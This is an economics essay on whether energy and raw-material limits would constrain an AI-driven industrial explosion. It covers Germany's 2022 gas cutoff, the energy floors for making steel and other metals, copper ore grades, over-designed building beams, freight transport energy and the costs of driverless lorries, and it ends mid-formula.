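When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about 55 percent of its gas from Russia. In March, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* that losing all Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run. Studies paid for by unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent, and the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models.

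The forecasts differed mainly over σ, the elasticity of substitution between gas and other inputs. Moll and colleagues illustrate its effect with a production function in which gas makes up 1 percent of costs. If σ is zero, a 20 percent cut in gas lowers output by 20 percent. If σ is 0.05, the same cut lowers output by only 2.7 percent.

| Cut in gas supply | σ = 0 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
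|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 18% | 1.0% |

A little substitution removes most of the loss from a moderate shortage but helps much less in a severe one. At a 30 percent cut, the losses predicted with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.05 and 0.1 differ by about as much as industry's forecasts and the economists'.

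Russia reduced gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. Between July and the following March, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its normal consumption. Extra imports from other countries replaced 33 percentage points of that. Germany also cut consumption by 20 percent, with industry using 26 percent less and households 17 percent less. Mild weather accounted for less than 13 percent of the gas saved in 2022. GDP still grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022 as a whole, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

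Gas's share of German spending rose from about 1 to 4 percent. In the production function above, a fourfold rise in that share after a 20 percent cut in gas implies a σ of about 0.14 and a loss of about half a percent of output. That calculation leaves out some costs, such as the effect on other businesses when households have less to spend. The one-year loss was 4 percent of GDP by one later estimate, above the top of the economists' range but well below the 12 percent predicted in the most pessimistic studies.

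Industry was right that many individual processes could not do without gas. Production in energy-intensive industries fell nearly 20 percent, but this barely affected the factories they supplied. BASF, for instance, made less ammonia in Ludwigshafen and imported it from its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper. Even without imports, an economy can be more flexible than its factories. If each plant has a fixed recipe but some recipes need less gas, a higher gas price moves production to the plants that need less. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that a whole economy of such plants can behave as if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were 1.

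Government policy also helped, because Germany based its payments to households on their past gas use, so those that cut back still saved the full market price of the gas they didn't use. Hassan (2023) pointed out in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that forecasts like Bachmann's assume price signals stay intact, and that governments often weaken them.

The case is weaker evidence about the world economy, which can't import ammonia and other energy-intensive products as a single country can. Some of the adjustment came from lost production that has not returned. Energy-intensive output was 15.2 percent lower in March 2026 than in February 2022, according to osna.fm's *High Energy Prices Drive Major Production Slump in German Heavy Industry*, and Clean Energy Wire reports a 25 percent fall for glass, ceramics and stone. Chemical firms have had particular trouble because they use gas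 as a raw material as well as for energy. Their revenue has dropped by around 22 percent since 2022, DW reports.

The Iran war has tested the world's ability to adjust to scarce oil. By August 2026 it had disrupted more than two billion barrels of oil shipments, yet the International Monetary Fund still expected the world economy to grow by 3 percent that year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations*. The market had started with a surplus, governments released 273 million barrels from their reserves, Gulf producers sent oil through spare pipelines, and China cut its seaborne crude imports by more than 40 percent. But reserves can cover a shortage only temporarily, and Bittle (2026), in *Why the Iran war hasn’t caused a global oil crisis*, reported in July that experts did not expect the adjustment to last. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had warned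 in June that disruption into the next year would push some economies into recession, according to AsiaOne's *Disruption of Mideast energy supplies into next year would slam global economy* (2026).

Permanent substitution looks much slower. In November the International Energy Agency estimated that countries' efforts to protect themselves after the Iran war could cut oil demand by just over 4 percent by 2035, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*.

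### The cost of scarcity over a century

Nordhaus also estimated how much scarcity would slow growth between 1980 and 2050. For each resource, he calculated this drag as the difference between expected output and what output would be if the resource stayed available without limit at current prices.

| Source of drag | Reduction in annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 0.155 |
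| Land | 0.052 |
| Local pollution | 0.044 |
| Other minerals | 0.029 |
| Greenhouse warming | 0.029 |
| Total | 0.31 |

This would lower growth in output per person from 1.6 to about 1.3 percent a year. Nordhaus called the figures extremely tentative, and they leave out deforestation and the loss of species. For metals and fuels, the small drag is consistent with the long record of prices. Relative to wages, US oil and coal prices fell by a factor of five to six between 1880 and 1970, and most metals also became much cheaper over the century. According to interest.co.nz, the economist Julian Simon bet the environmentalist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over a decade, and all five did.

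The decline in resource prices relative to wages mostly stopped around 1970. It is also a poor guide to an economy with abundant AI, because it partly reflects rising wages. Nordhaus concluded that resources had become less scarce relative to labour. If AI and robots make labour plentiful, that could reverse even if no mines are exhausted.

### When growth is faster than substitution

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's research note on the industrial explosion, argues that raw materials are unlikely to stop rapid growth. He says they have not stopped growth before, and that the extra labour and capital behind faster growth could also extract more materials. He accepts that σ is probably below 1 but expects the economy to spend some of its extra output on increasing supply. He also notes that only a minority of GDP has been spent on obtaining raw materials in recent centuries.

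One critic replied that this record covers a limited range. World output has grown 10,000- to 100,000-fold in 10,000 years, so it would be surprising if materials stopped the next tenfold increase, but much less surprising if they stopped one of the next three. For most of those 10,000 years, land held living standards down. The record of cheap materials comes from the past two centuries, when growth was slow enough for miners and inventors to keep up.

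An economy uses less of a finite stock to reach a given size if it grows faster. If resource use grows in step with output, an economy that grows sixfold at 2.6 percent a year uses about 190 years' worth of consumption at its initial rate along the way. One that doubles every year uses only about seven years' worth, because it gets there sooner. Rapid growth is therefore less likely to exhaust a mine before the economy reaches a given size, though staying at that size or growing beyond it would soon do so.

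Expanding supply quickly enough is a harder problem. If a new mine takes five years to open, an economy growing at 3 percent a year needs 16 percent more ore by the time it opens, whereas one that doubles every year needs 32 times as much. Suppose energy accounts for 5 percent of spending and its supply cannot grow at all during the wait. If σ is 0.5, output could rise at most 20-fold. If σ is 0.05, which is nearer to the short-run evidence, output could rise by at most 17 percent, and an economy trying to double every year would reach that limit within months.

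Fast growth speeds up substitution that depends on new equipment, because new machines soon outnumber old ones. If 5 percent of machines wear out each year, an economy growing at 3 percent needs almost nine years for half of its machines to be new. If output and machines double every year, it needs 11 months. In Casey's putty-clay model, better designs would therefore spread about nine times as fast. Cheap cognitive labour could produce those designs in time, though some would still need months or years of testing.

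This benefit depends on full automation. In the thinking-only case, AI could work out how every factory could use less gas, but the same limited number of fitters would have to install the new burners. The one-off gain in output could then arrive faster than people could replace the equipment, and the economy would stay closer to its short-run elasticity.

Davidson's argument therefore holds best for materials whose supply can expand about as fast as the economy. Using less energy per unit of output cannot make up for a large energy shortfall for long. Even if an economy could repeat Germany's 20 percent saving for every fuel without losing output, the energy freed would support less than four months of growth at one doubling a year.

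## The energy and ore needed to make steel and other materials

Steelmakers produced 1,849 million tonnes of steel in 2025 and used an average of about 21 gigajoules (billion joules) of energy per tonne, or 21 MJ/kg, according to *Energy use in the steel industry*, a fact sheet from the trade association worldsteel. Cheap cognitive labour could reduce total energy use by improving the processes or by designing things that need less steel. Thermodynamics limits how far the energy per tonne can fall, and the loads that structures carry limit how light the structures can be.

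### From ore to beam

Iron ore is mainly iron oxide, so making iron means removing the oxygen, and most mills do this with carbon. They bake fine ore into porous lumps (sintering) and bake coal into coke, which is mostly carbon. In a blast furnace, the burning coke supplies heat and a gas that removes oxygen from the ore. The resulting liquid iron contains about 5 percent carbon, too much for steel, so a basic oxygen furnace blows oxygen through it to burn off most of the carbon. The mill then casts the steel into blocks, reheats them and rolls them into bars or beams.

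*World Best Practice Energy Intensity Values for Selected Industrial Sectors* (Worrell, Price and colleagues, 2007) estimates how much energy each step takes with the most efficient processes in commercial use anywhere. These are its rounded figures for a tonne of hot-rolled bar.

| Step | Final energy (GJ/t) | Primary energy (GJ/t) |
|---|---|---|
| Sintering the ore | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Making coke | 0.8 | 1.1 |
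| Blast furnace | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Basic oxygen furnace | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Refining and casting | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hot rolling | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Total | 16.5 | 18.2 |

The blast furnace uses about three-quarters of the energy. The basic oxygen furnace's net energy use is negative because burning the carbon in the iron releases more energy than the furnace uses. Worldsteel estimates that mining, preparing and transporting the raw materials account for about a tenth of the total energy needed to make a tonne of steel this way.

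Final energy is what the plant itself uses. Primary energy also counts the fuel lost in generating and transmitting the plant's electricity, which Worrell and colleagues put at 67 percent of the fuel burned. The two figures differ little for blast-furnace steel, which gets most of its energy from coal, but they differ a lot for aluminium, because smelters use an electric current to separate the metal from its oxide. Best practice for aluminium is 70.6 GJ per tonne in final energy and 174 GJ in primary energy, which implies that about 51 of the 70.6 GJ arrive as electricity. A solar farm burns no fuel, so final energy is the better estimate of the energy needed to make materials in an electrified economy.

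### The thermodynamic floor

The thermodynamic floor for a material is the change in Gibbs free energy, G, between the raw materials and the product. At constant temperature and pressure, this is the least work that can turn one into the other:

ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

Here ΔH is the total energy the reaction absorbs, T is the absolute temperature and ΔS is the increase in entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Splitting iron oxide into iron and oxygen at room temperature absorbs 7.38 MJ per kilogram of iron. The oxygen leaves as a gas, which has far more entropy than the solid ore, so 0.73 MJ of this can come from the surroundings as heat. The other 6.65 MJ has to come from electricity or fuel.

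*Theoretical Minimum Energies To Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* (Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues, 2000) gives a higher minimum of 8.6 MJ/kg for steel from pure ore. This includes all the heat the reaction absorbs, plus 1.3 MJ/kg for heating and melting the iron. A perfect plant would recover the melting heat as the steel cooled, so the Gibbs floor excludes it. Pure scrap needs only the 1.3 MJ/kg, because its oxygen was removed when the iron was first made.

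| Material (MJ/kg) | Floor | Best practice, final | Best practice, primary | Average or typical today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel from ore | 6.6 | 16.5 | 18.2 | 21 (includes scrap-based steel) |
| Aluminium from ore | 29 | 70.6 | 174 | 76 |
| Portland cement | about 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | – |
| Copper | below 0 | – | – | 37 |

The minimum energies for the metals, and the typical figures for aluminium and copper, come from Binder's tables. Binder's 76 MJ/kg for aluminium is far below best practice in primary energy, so it makes sense only if it counts electricity as delivered. The best steel and aluminium plants use about two and a half times the minimum. Cement has a low minimum because its calcium stays bonded to oxygen. The kiln only has to drive carbon dioxide out of limestone and combine what remains with silica. Copper's minimum is negative because most copper ore is a sulphide, and oxidising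 the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal absorbs.

Binder puts the energy needed to make carbon steel at 13 MJ/kg. Best practice is 16.5 MJ/kg for steel made from ore and 4.3 MJ/kg for steel made from scrap. Oxygen furnaces made 69.4 percent of steel in 2025 and electric arc furnaces, which mostly melt scrap, made 30.3 percent, according to Technical Textiles' *Global Recycled Steel Use Rises Despite Lower Steel Production, Reveals BIR Report*. If every mill matched best practice, this mix would average 12.8 MJ/kg, close to Binder's figure. An economy growing too fast to have much scrap would need to make more of its steel from ore, so 13 MJ/kg is optimistic for such an economy.

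### Why improvement slows near the floor

Steelmaking used about 50 GJ of energy per tonne in the 1960s, and the industry had cut that by more than half by 2007. worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators Report 2025* (2025) gives an average of 20.1 GJ per tonne in 2007, a low of 19.5 in 2018 and 20.95 in 2024. The average rises when more steel comes from ore instead of scrap, which could hide some improvement at individual mills, and the latest data cover only about half of world output. Even so, the lack of a clear decline since 2007 suggests that the industry has already made the easy savings.

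One reason is that a process running exactly at its floor would take forever. Heat flows only from hot to cold, and the flow through a heat exchanger is

heat flow = U × A × ΔT

where U depends on the materials, A is the surface area and ΔT is the temperature difference between the two sides. A smaller ΔT wastes less of the heat's capacity to do work, but the exchanger then needs more area to move the same amount of heat. Halving the loss takes about twice the area, and halving it again takes four times the original area. Electrolysis has a similar trade-off, because running a cell at a lower current wastes less electricity but produces less metal, so the smelter needs more cells.

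A more efficient plant is usually bigger or more complicated, so it takes more steel and energy to build. In a slow-growing economy, decades of fuel savings can make up for this. An economy that doubles every year allows much less time for those savings to accumulate, so it might make sense to build plants that waste more energy but take less steel.

Better thinking can still save energy where the waste comes from how a plant is organised. Fruehan and colleagues calculated that hot-rolling steel into flat sheet needs only 0.03 GJ per tonne in theory, while mills used 2.0 to 2.4. Much of the difference goes to reheating steel that has cooled since it was cast. Sending slabs straight from the caster to the rolling mill would save about 80 percent of the total rolling energy. Doing so is partly a scheduling problem, which AI could solve, but the caster and rolling mill must also be close together.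 According to Worrell and colleagues, thin-slab casting, in which the mill casts steel close to its final thickness, cuts the combined energy use of casting and rolling from 1.9 GJ per tonne to 0.2, though a firm would have to build new machines.

Decades of research can also fail to improve a chemical process. Titanium producers still use an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. AI might find a replacement, since the obstacle seems to be missing knowledge, but nobody can tell in advance whether a cheaper process exists.

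### The energy in one year's steel

At 20.95 GJ per tonne, making the 1,849 million tonnes of steel produced in 2025 would take 38.7 exajoules (EJ, or 10¹⁸ joules), an average of 1.2 terawatts (trillion watts) over the year. About 630 million tonnes of the steel came from scrap.

| How the world makes its steel | Energy for one year (EJ) | Average power (TW) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 38.7 | 1.23 |
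| Best practice, today's mix of methods | 24 (final) to 28 (primary) | 0.75 to 0.88 |
| Thermodynamic floor, all from ore | 12.2 | 0.39 |
| Thermodynamic floor, with today's scrap | 8.0 | 0.26 |

The figure in the best-practice row is slightly too low, because some electric furnaces melt iron that came from ore. Bringing every mill up to best practice would cut energy use by 28 to 39 percent. If steel output doubled every year, growth would cancel that saving in six to nine months. Even with a perfect process, energy use would return to today's level in about two years at that growth rate.

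In *The Energy Required to Produce Materials*, Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues (2013) asked whether the makers of five materials, including steel, cement and aluminium, could meet a less extreme goal of halving their total energy use by 2050 while doubling output. This would require 75 percent less energy per tonne. For steel, that would reduce today's average to 5.2 GJ per tonne, which is below the minimum needed to make steel from ore, so no process can reach it without a large share of scrap.

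### Copper and the grade of ore

Copper takes about 37 MJ/kg, despite its negative floor, because so much rock comes with it. Average ore now contains about 0.5 percent copper, so a mine has to dig up, crush and grind some 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. In 1900 the ore was about 2 percent copper and 50 tonnes were enough. A simple formula gives the effect:

energy per tonne of metal = s + r/g

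Here s is the energy for smelting and refining, r is the energy to mine and grind a tonne of rock, and g is the ore grade as a fraction. The smelting term hardly depends on the grade, because copper mills separate out a concentrate of about 30 percent copper whatever ore they start with. For example, if r is 0.1 GJ and s is 15 GJ, the total, s + r/g, is 35 GJ per tonne of copper at a grade of 0.5 percent, 55 GJ at 0.25 percent, and 82 GJ at 0.15 percent.

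In this example, halving the ore grade raises the total energy by 57 percent rather than doubling it, which agrees fairly well with measurements. Fizaine and Court's study of 34 metals, cited in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, found that energy use varies with ore grade to the power −0.6, so halving the grade raises energy use by 52 percent. The energy for mining and grinding alone can rise faster than r/g, because poorer ore often needs finer grinding to free the mineral grains.

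The formula may also fail abruptly. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals such as copper, nickel and zinc occur in two forms. Above a grade of roughly 0.1 percent, they form separate mineral grains, which a mill can separate from the ground rock by flotation. Below that grade, single atoms of the metal sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them means breaking down the whole rock chemically. This multiplies the energy needed by an estimated 100 to 1,000 times, a jump geologists call Skinner's barrier. Common metals such as iron and aluminium have no such barrier.

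*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how close a larger economy would get to the barrier. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the economy's buildings and machines would take about 800 million tonnes more. The table shows the same calculation for larger economies, assuming that miners take the better ores first and that the capital needed for mining rises as 1/g.

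| Size of economy | New copper needed (million tonnes) | Grade of the last ore mined | Mining capital per tonne, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 800 | 0.37% | 1.3 |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

Known reserves, the copper that firms can profitably mine now, total 980 million tonnes, enough for the first doubling. Estimates of all the copper in the ground, including undiscovered deposits, range from 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes. An economy ten times the size of today's that used copper as we do would need more than that, and ore containing 0.15 percent copper is below the practical limit for ordinary milling, about 0.2 percent. The last row therefore suggests that such an economy would have to use other materials instead.

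Up to that point, better mining can offset falling ore grades. Copper grades fell by three-quarters over a century, yet most metals became cheaper relative to wages because mining improved faster than the ore got worse. AI could help by finding richer deposits or picking out barren rock before the mill grinds it. But the easy gains may be running out. In Chile, grades fell by 25 percent between 2003 and 2013 while the mines' energy use rose by 46 percent, partly because they produced more.

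### Aluminium and other substitutes

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. It has 61 percent of copper's conductivity, so a wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but the thicker wire weighs only half as much because aluminium is so light. At 76 MJ/kg, half a kilogram of aluminium takes 38 MJ to make, while the kilogram of copper it replaces takes 37 MJ. Switching therefore takes almost no extra energy today, and it will save energy as copper ore gets poorer. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper, which is a drawback in a car but acceptable in most factories.

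Aluminium is plentiful, making up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. Miners prefer bauxite, but clay could supply aluminium at a higher price. The best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that even a tenfold increase in extraction would raise the capital needed to mine each tonne by at most 40 percent.

Reserves quoted in years can mislead because extraction may grow. Iron ore reserves are 190 billion tonnes and miners extract 2.5 billion a year, so reserves would last 76 years at the present rate. If extraction doubled every year, they would last less than six. Identified resources are more than four times as large, at 800 billion tonnes, but would last only two years longer. By the time those resources ran out, the world would be using over 200 times as much iron ore each year as it does now, so other limits would probably have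 stopped the growth first.

Several minor metals are harder to supply in larger amounts because miners produce them as by-products. Magnets for high-temperature motors contain a little dysprosium, which always occurs with other rare earth elements in proportions set by geology. To get enough of it, a much larger economy might have to mine 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths and throw most of them away. Ferrite magnets need no dysprosium but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Cheap cognitive labour should speed up the design of a better magnet made from common elements, which would remove the shortage. Battery makers have already made a similar substitution for cobalt, which is mostly a by-product of copper and nickel mining. Lithium iron phosphate batteries contain no cobalt and have a large share of the market.

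### Over-design in buildings

Most steel beams in buildings are heavier than they need to be. In *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, Moynihan and Allwood (2014) collected designs for 23 steel-framed UK buildings, mainly schools, offices and housing. For each of 10,130 beams, they calculated the utilisation ratio, which is the greatest load effect on the beam divided by the limit in the design code. They checked bending, shear, compression, buckling and sag, and used the highest ratio. A beam with a ratio of 1 is exactly as strong or stiff as the code requires.

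The average ratio, weighted by mass, was 0.54. Steel mills sell beams in fixed sizes, so the average cannot reach 1, but choosing the lightest adequate size every time would bring it to about 0.9. Moynihan and Allwood concluded that designers could remove 36 percent of the beam steel with no loss of safety or service. If designers could remove the same proportion of all the steel in the world's buildings, they would save 106 million tonnes a year, or about 7 percent of world steel production at the time.

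Both figures are probably somewhat high. Moynihan and Allwood assume that a beam's mass is proportional to its capacity, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If beams keep the same proportions, their bending strength grows with the cube of their size, while their mass per metre grows only with the square. A beam that needs 60 percent of its present strength (0.54 divided by 0.9) would then be 29 percent lighter, or 23 percent lighter if sag is the limit. The world total also applies a result for British beams to every kind of steel in buildings, including the bars inside concrete. On the other hand, the University of Cambridge reports that recent studies found that up to 40 percent of the material in building frames could be removed within the design codes. It blames poor optimisation, as well as excessive allowances for people and furniture and overly strict limits on vibration.

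The main cause of the waste that Moynihan and Allwood measured is rationalisation, in which an engineer designs the most heavily loaded beam on a floor and then copies it to places with lighter loads. In a typical building, five beam sizes account for about three-quarters of all beams. Julian Allwood says in the University of Cambridge's *Better building through design* that engineers rarely optimise structures because "it would take too much time". One small office in the sample, with only 35 beams, had an average utilisation ratio of 0.96 by mass. Its engineer had enough time to design it thoroughly, and nobody asked for late changes.

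Free cognitive labour would give every building that much design time. But repetition also saves physical work, because identical beams are easier to cut, drill and put in the right place. For each pound British builders spent on plain steel, they spent about £1 on fabrication labour in 1960 and £2.88 by 1990. In the thinking-only case, fabricators and site workers would become scarcer relative to everything else, so firms might choose to waste even more steel to save their time. Under full automation, a robot could cut a thousand different beams about as easily as a thousand identical ones, and most of the reason for over-design would disappear.

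### Scrap, reuse and blended cement

Recycling saves far more energy per tonne than any likely improvement to a blast furnace. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Productivity for Industrial Competitiveness* puts the saving at about 95 percent for aluminium and 60 to 80 percent for steel. Reusing a steel beam also avoids remelting and rolling, which take 4.3 GJ per tonne at best practice. AI could keep track of old beams and match them to new buildings, though people or robots would still have to unbolt, test and move them. Each tonne of offcuts avoided saves the same 4.3 GJ, because offcuts are otherwise remelted and rolled again.

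The supply of scrap steel depends on how much steel the economy made decades ago. If steel goods last 40 years and output grows by 3 percent a year, the steel reaching the end of its life equals about 30 percent of current production. If output doubles every year, scrap would equal only about a thousandth of current production, even if goods lasted just ten years. A rapidly growing economy would therefore have to make nearly all its steel from ore, at 16.5 GJ per tonne or more.

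Most of the energy used to make cement goes into clinker, the hard lumps that come out of the kiln, so producers can save energy by replacing some of the clinker with other powders. Under best practice, making a tonne of cement takes 3.0 GJ, which falls to 1.9 GJ with blast-furnace slag or 2.5 GJ with ash from coal power stations. Both are wastes from industries that burn coal, so an economy that gave up coal would need other ingredients, and AI could help with the chemistry of finding them.

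The IEA's *Material Efficiency in Clean Energy Transitions* projects that all such measures together could reduce world demand in 2060 by 24 percent for steel, 17 percent for aluminium and 15 percent for cement, compared with what it would otherwise be. AI might achieve larger reductions, especially with robots to carry out the designs.

### Why structures have a minimum mass

The simplest structure is a rod with a weight hanging from it. The least mass it can have is

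mass = density × load × length / strength

A ten-metre rod of ordinary structural steel holding up ten tonnes has to weigh about 22 kilograms, before any margin for safety. An alloy twice as strong would halve the weight. Better knowledge has also reduced the safety margin. British engineers in the 1880s designed steel to carry four times the expected load, while the current European code requires only 1.3 to 1.45 times. Little more can be cut, because loads and the strength of steel both vary.

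Stronger alloys do much less for floors, which also have to be stiff. The sag in the middle of an evenly loaded beam is

sag = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

where w is the load per metre, L is the span, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. All ordinary steels have nearly the same E, about 210 gigapascals, however strong they are. When sag sets the size of a beam, a stronger steel therefore saves nothing, and engineers told Moynihan and Allwood that this was the main limit in several of the 23 buildings. The fourth power makes long spans expensive. Doubling the span multiplies the sag by 16, so the beam needs 16 times the I to stay within the same limit.

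Changing a beam's shape can save more steel than using stronger steel. Bending is greatest in the middle of a beam and falls to zero at its ends, so a beam that tapers to match can be 30 percent lighter than a standard one. Making a beam deeper also increases its second moment of area, I, with little extra steel. But the steel in a deep, thin beam buckles sideways before it reaches its full strength, and deeper floors make a building taller. In two of the buildings, the designers chose shallower, heavier beams because taller walls would have needed more cladding.

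## The cost of moving goods over distance

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making a tonne of steel, but not for moving it along a level road. The steel holds no more energy at the end of a 1,000-kilometre journey than at the start, and an ideal vehicle could recover its kinetic energy by braking. At 90 km/h, that kinetic energy is only 0.3 MJ per tonne. Real lorries use more than 2,000 times as much energy per tonne on such a journey because they have to overcome friction and push air aside. Engineers can keep reducing this energy use, provided that customers accept larger or slower vehicles.

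### Rolling, drag and lift

A tyre flattens where it meets the road and loses some energy as heat each time it springs back. The resulting force is

rolling resistance = C × weight

where C is about 0.006 for a good lorry tyre and 0.001 to 0.002 for a steel wheel on a rail, which hardly deforms. This force barely changes with speed, but air drag rises with its square:

air drag = ½ρC_dAv²

Here ρ is the density of the air, A is the vehicle's frontal area, C_d depends on its shape and v is its speed.

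With typical values, a full 40-tonne lorry at 90 km/h has to overcome about 2,350 newtons of rolling resistance and 2,250 newtons of drag. A force of one newton acting over a metre takes one joule, so each kilometre takes 4.6 MJ at the wheels. An engine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into motion would use 11.5 MJ of fuel energy per kilometre. US lorries averaged 7.43 miles per gallon in 2025, or about 11.3 MJ per kilometre, according to Overdrive's *Trucking's 2025 operating costs hit all-time high* (2026). Doubling the speed would quadruple the drag, and each kilometre would take about two and a half times as much energy.

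Water holds a ship up, so its engines only have to overcome friction along the hull, eddies and waves. Doubling every dimension of a ship gives it eight times the capacity but only four times the wetted surface, which halves the friction per tonne. Wave resistance climbs steeply once a ship travels about as fast as a wave the length of its hull, and this sets a rough speed limit.

An aircraft has to hold itself up by pushing air downwards. Its drag is approximately

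drag = aρv² + b/(ρv²)

where a and b depend on the aircraft's shape and weight. The first term is ordinary air drag. The second is the cost of lift, which rises at low speed because the wings meet less air each second and have to push it down harder. The lowest possible drag is 2√(ab), whatever the density of the air, but the speed at which it occurs is proportional to 1/√ρ. At an altitude of 10 kilometres the air is about a third as dense as at sea level, so an airliner can fly 1.7 times as fast for the same drag. It can't save fuel by flying much slower, as a ship or lorry can.

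### The price of speed

Gabrielli and von Kármán (1950), in *What Price Speed?*, compared ships, trains, road vehicles and aircraft by a single number, the specific resistance:

ε = P / (W × V)

P is the vehicle's maximum power, W its total weight and V its top speed. The result is a force divided by a weight, like a coefficient of friction for the whole vehicle. It was about 0.0025 for American freight trains at 60 mph, 0.04 for lorries at the same speed, and 0.08 for airliners at 200 to 300 mph. The lorry figure overstates the force needed on level ground, because much of the engine's power is a reserve for hills. The full lorry above needs a force of only about 0.012 times its weight.

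When Gabrielli and von Kármán plotted specific resistance against speed, every vehicle travelling on its own lay above a sloping line, ε ≈ 0.00011 × V, with V in km/h. On that line, moving a tonne of vehicle and cargo one kilometre takes about 0.1 MJ at 100 km/h and 1 MJ at 1,000 km/h. Halving the journey time along the line doubles the energy and quadruples the power. For a particular vehicle near its limits, power rises much more steeply with speed. A merchant ship at the highest speeds then in use needed about 6 percent more power to go 1 percent faster. Freight trains fall below the line because the wagons behind the locomotive shelter one another from the wind.

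Gabrielli and von Kármán suspected that the line depended on the strength of materials relative to their density, and they expected better materials to shift it. A longer ship, for example, could go faster but would need a heavier hull to withstand the bending. Engineers at Imperial College London redrew the diagram 55 years later in Ingenia's *What Price Speed – Revisited* and found that the best ships, trains and aircraft had all crossed below the line. The gains came mostly from gradual improvements, such as lighter structures and bigger vehicles. Concorde lay well above the line, and airlines gave it up on economic and environmental grounds.

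### Energy per tonne-kilometre

A tonne-kilometre is one tonne of cargo moved one kilometre. The materials engineer Michael Ashby gives the energy figures in the first column below. The other columns compare them with Binder's figure of 13 MJ/kg for making steel.

| Mode | Energy (MJ per tonne-km) | Energy for 1,000 km, relative to making the steel | Distance that takes as much energy as making the steel |
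|---|---|---|---|
| Very large container ship | 0.04 | 0.3% | 325,000 km |
| Bulk carrier | 0.11 | 0.8% | 118,000 km |
| Electric rail | 0.22 | 1.7% | 59,000 km |
| 40-tonne lorry | 0.82 | 6.3% | 16,000 km |
| Long-haul aircraft | 6.5 | 50% | 2,000 km |

Carrying steel 1,000 km by lorry uses 0.82 MJ/kg. A container ship could carry the steel round the world eight times using less energy than the mill used to make it. A steelworks' location therefore has little effect on the total energy needed to make and transport its steel, as long as most of the transport is by ship or train.

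Transport adds proportionally more energy to materials that take less energy to produce. Moving cement 1,000 km by lorry adds 27 percent to the energy needed to make it by the best current process. Iron ore concentrate takes about 0.15 MJ/kg to mine and prepare, so moving it the same distance would use more than five times as much energy as producing it.

The figure for aircraft is high because of the physics of lift. A modern airliner needs thrust equal to about an eighteenth of its weight, which takes 0.55 MJ of work per kilometre for each tonne in the air. If the engines turn 35 percent of the fuel's energy into useful work and cargo makes up a quarter of the weight, the aircraft uses 6.2 MJ of fuel energy per tonne-kilometre of cargo. Better engines or wings could reduce this somewhat, but even the best planning cannot make a heavy aircraft as energy-efficient as a ship.

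Planning can do more for lorries. If a lorry uses 11.3 MJ per kilometre, Ashby's figure implies an average load of about 14 tonnes, whereas a 40-tonne lorry can carry around 25. Filling it would increase its fuel use by about a sixth, because of the extra rolling resistance, but would cut the energy per tonne-kilometre by a third. Matching loads to empty lorries is cognitive labour, and AI should be good at it. But it cannot load every lorry to its weight limit, because some cargo takes up all the space long before then, and a town that consumes more than it makes will always send some lorries home empty.

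### A lorry without a driver

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI) surveys US haulage firms each year on the cost of running a lorry. The average for 2025 was $2.336 a mile, the highest on record. The figures below come from ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) and from the full breakdown in FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* (2026).

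| Cost | Cents per mile | Share of total | Share without the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's wages and benefits | 102.8 | 44% | – |
| Fuel | 48.2 | 21% | 37% |
| Lorry and trailer | 40.4 | 17% | 31% |
| Repairs and maintenance | 21.5 | 9% | 16% |
| Insurance | 10.6 | 5% | 8% |
| Tyres | 5.0 | 2% | 4% |
| Tolls and permits | 5.1 | 2% | 4% |
| Total | 233.6 | 100% | 130.8 cents |

Removing the driver cuts the cost by 44 percent, to $1.308 a mile. Fuel, the vehicle, tyres and repairs still cost $1.151, about half of today's total. The calculation leaves out the cost of sensors and computers, so it understates the cost of a driverless lorry, but it also leaves out some savings. The average lorry covers 85,991 miles a year, or about 236 a day, and a driverless one could cover more because it wouldn't have to stop for a driver to sleep. If lorries and trailers went twice as far for the same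 annual cost, that would save another 20 cents a mile. The real saving would be smaller because lorries wear out with distance as well as age.

Driving a lorry is mostly information processing, so AI could take over much of it even in the thinking-only case. People would still have to strap down loads, hitch trailers and mend engines. Under full automation, robots would do those jobs too, and would also build the lorries and produce the fuel. On the generous assumption that labour makes up 60 percent of the remaining cost, as it does of US income, and that robots do all this work for free, running the lorry would cost 52 cents a mile, a little over a fifth of today's figure. The true cost would be higher because robots need capital and energy of their own.

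A driverless lorry should also travel more slowly. Time costs money and drag costs fuel, so the part of the cost per mile that depends on speed is

h/v + kv²

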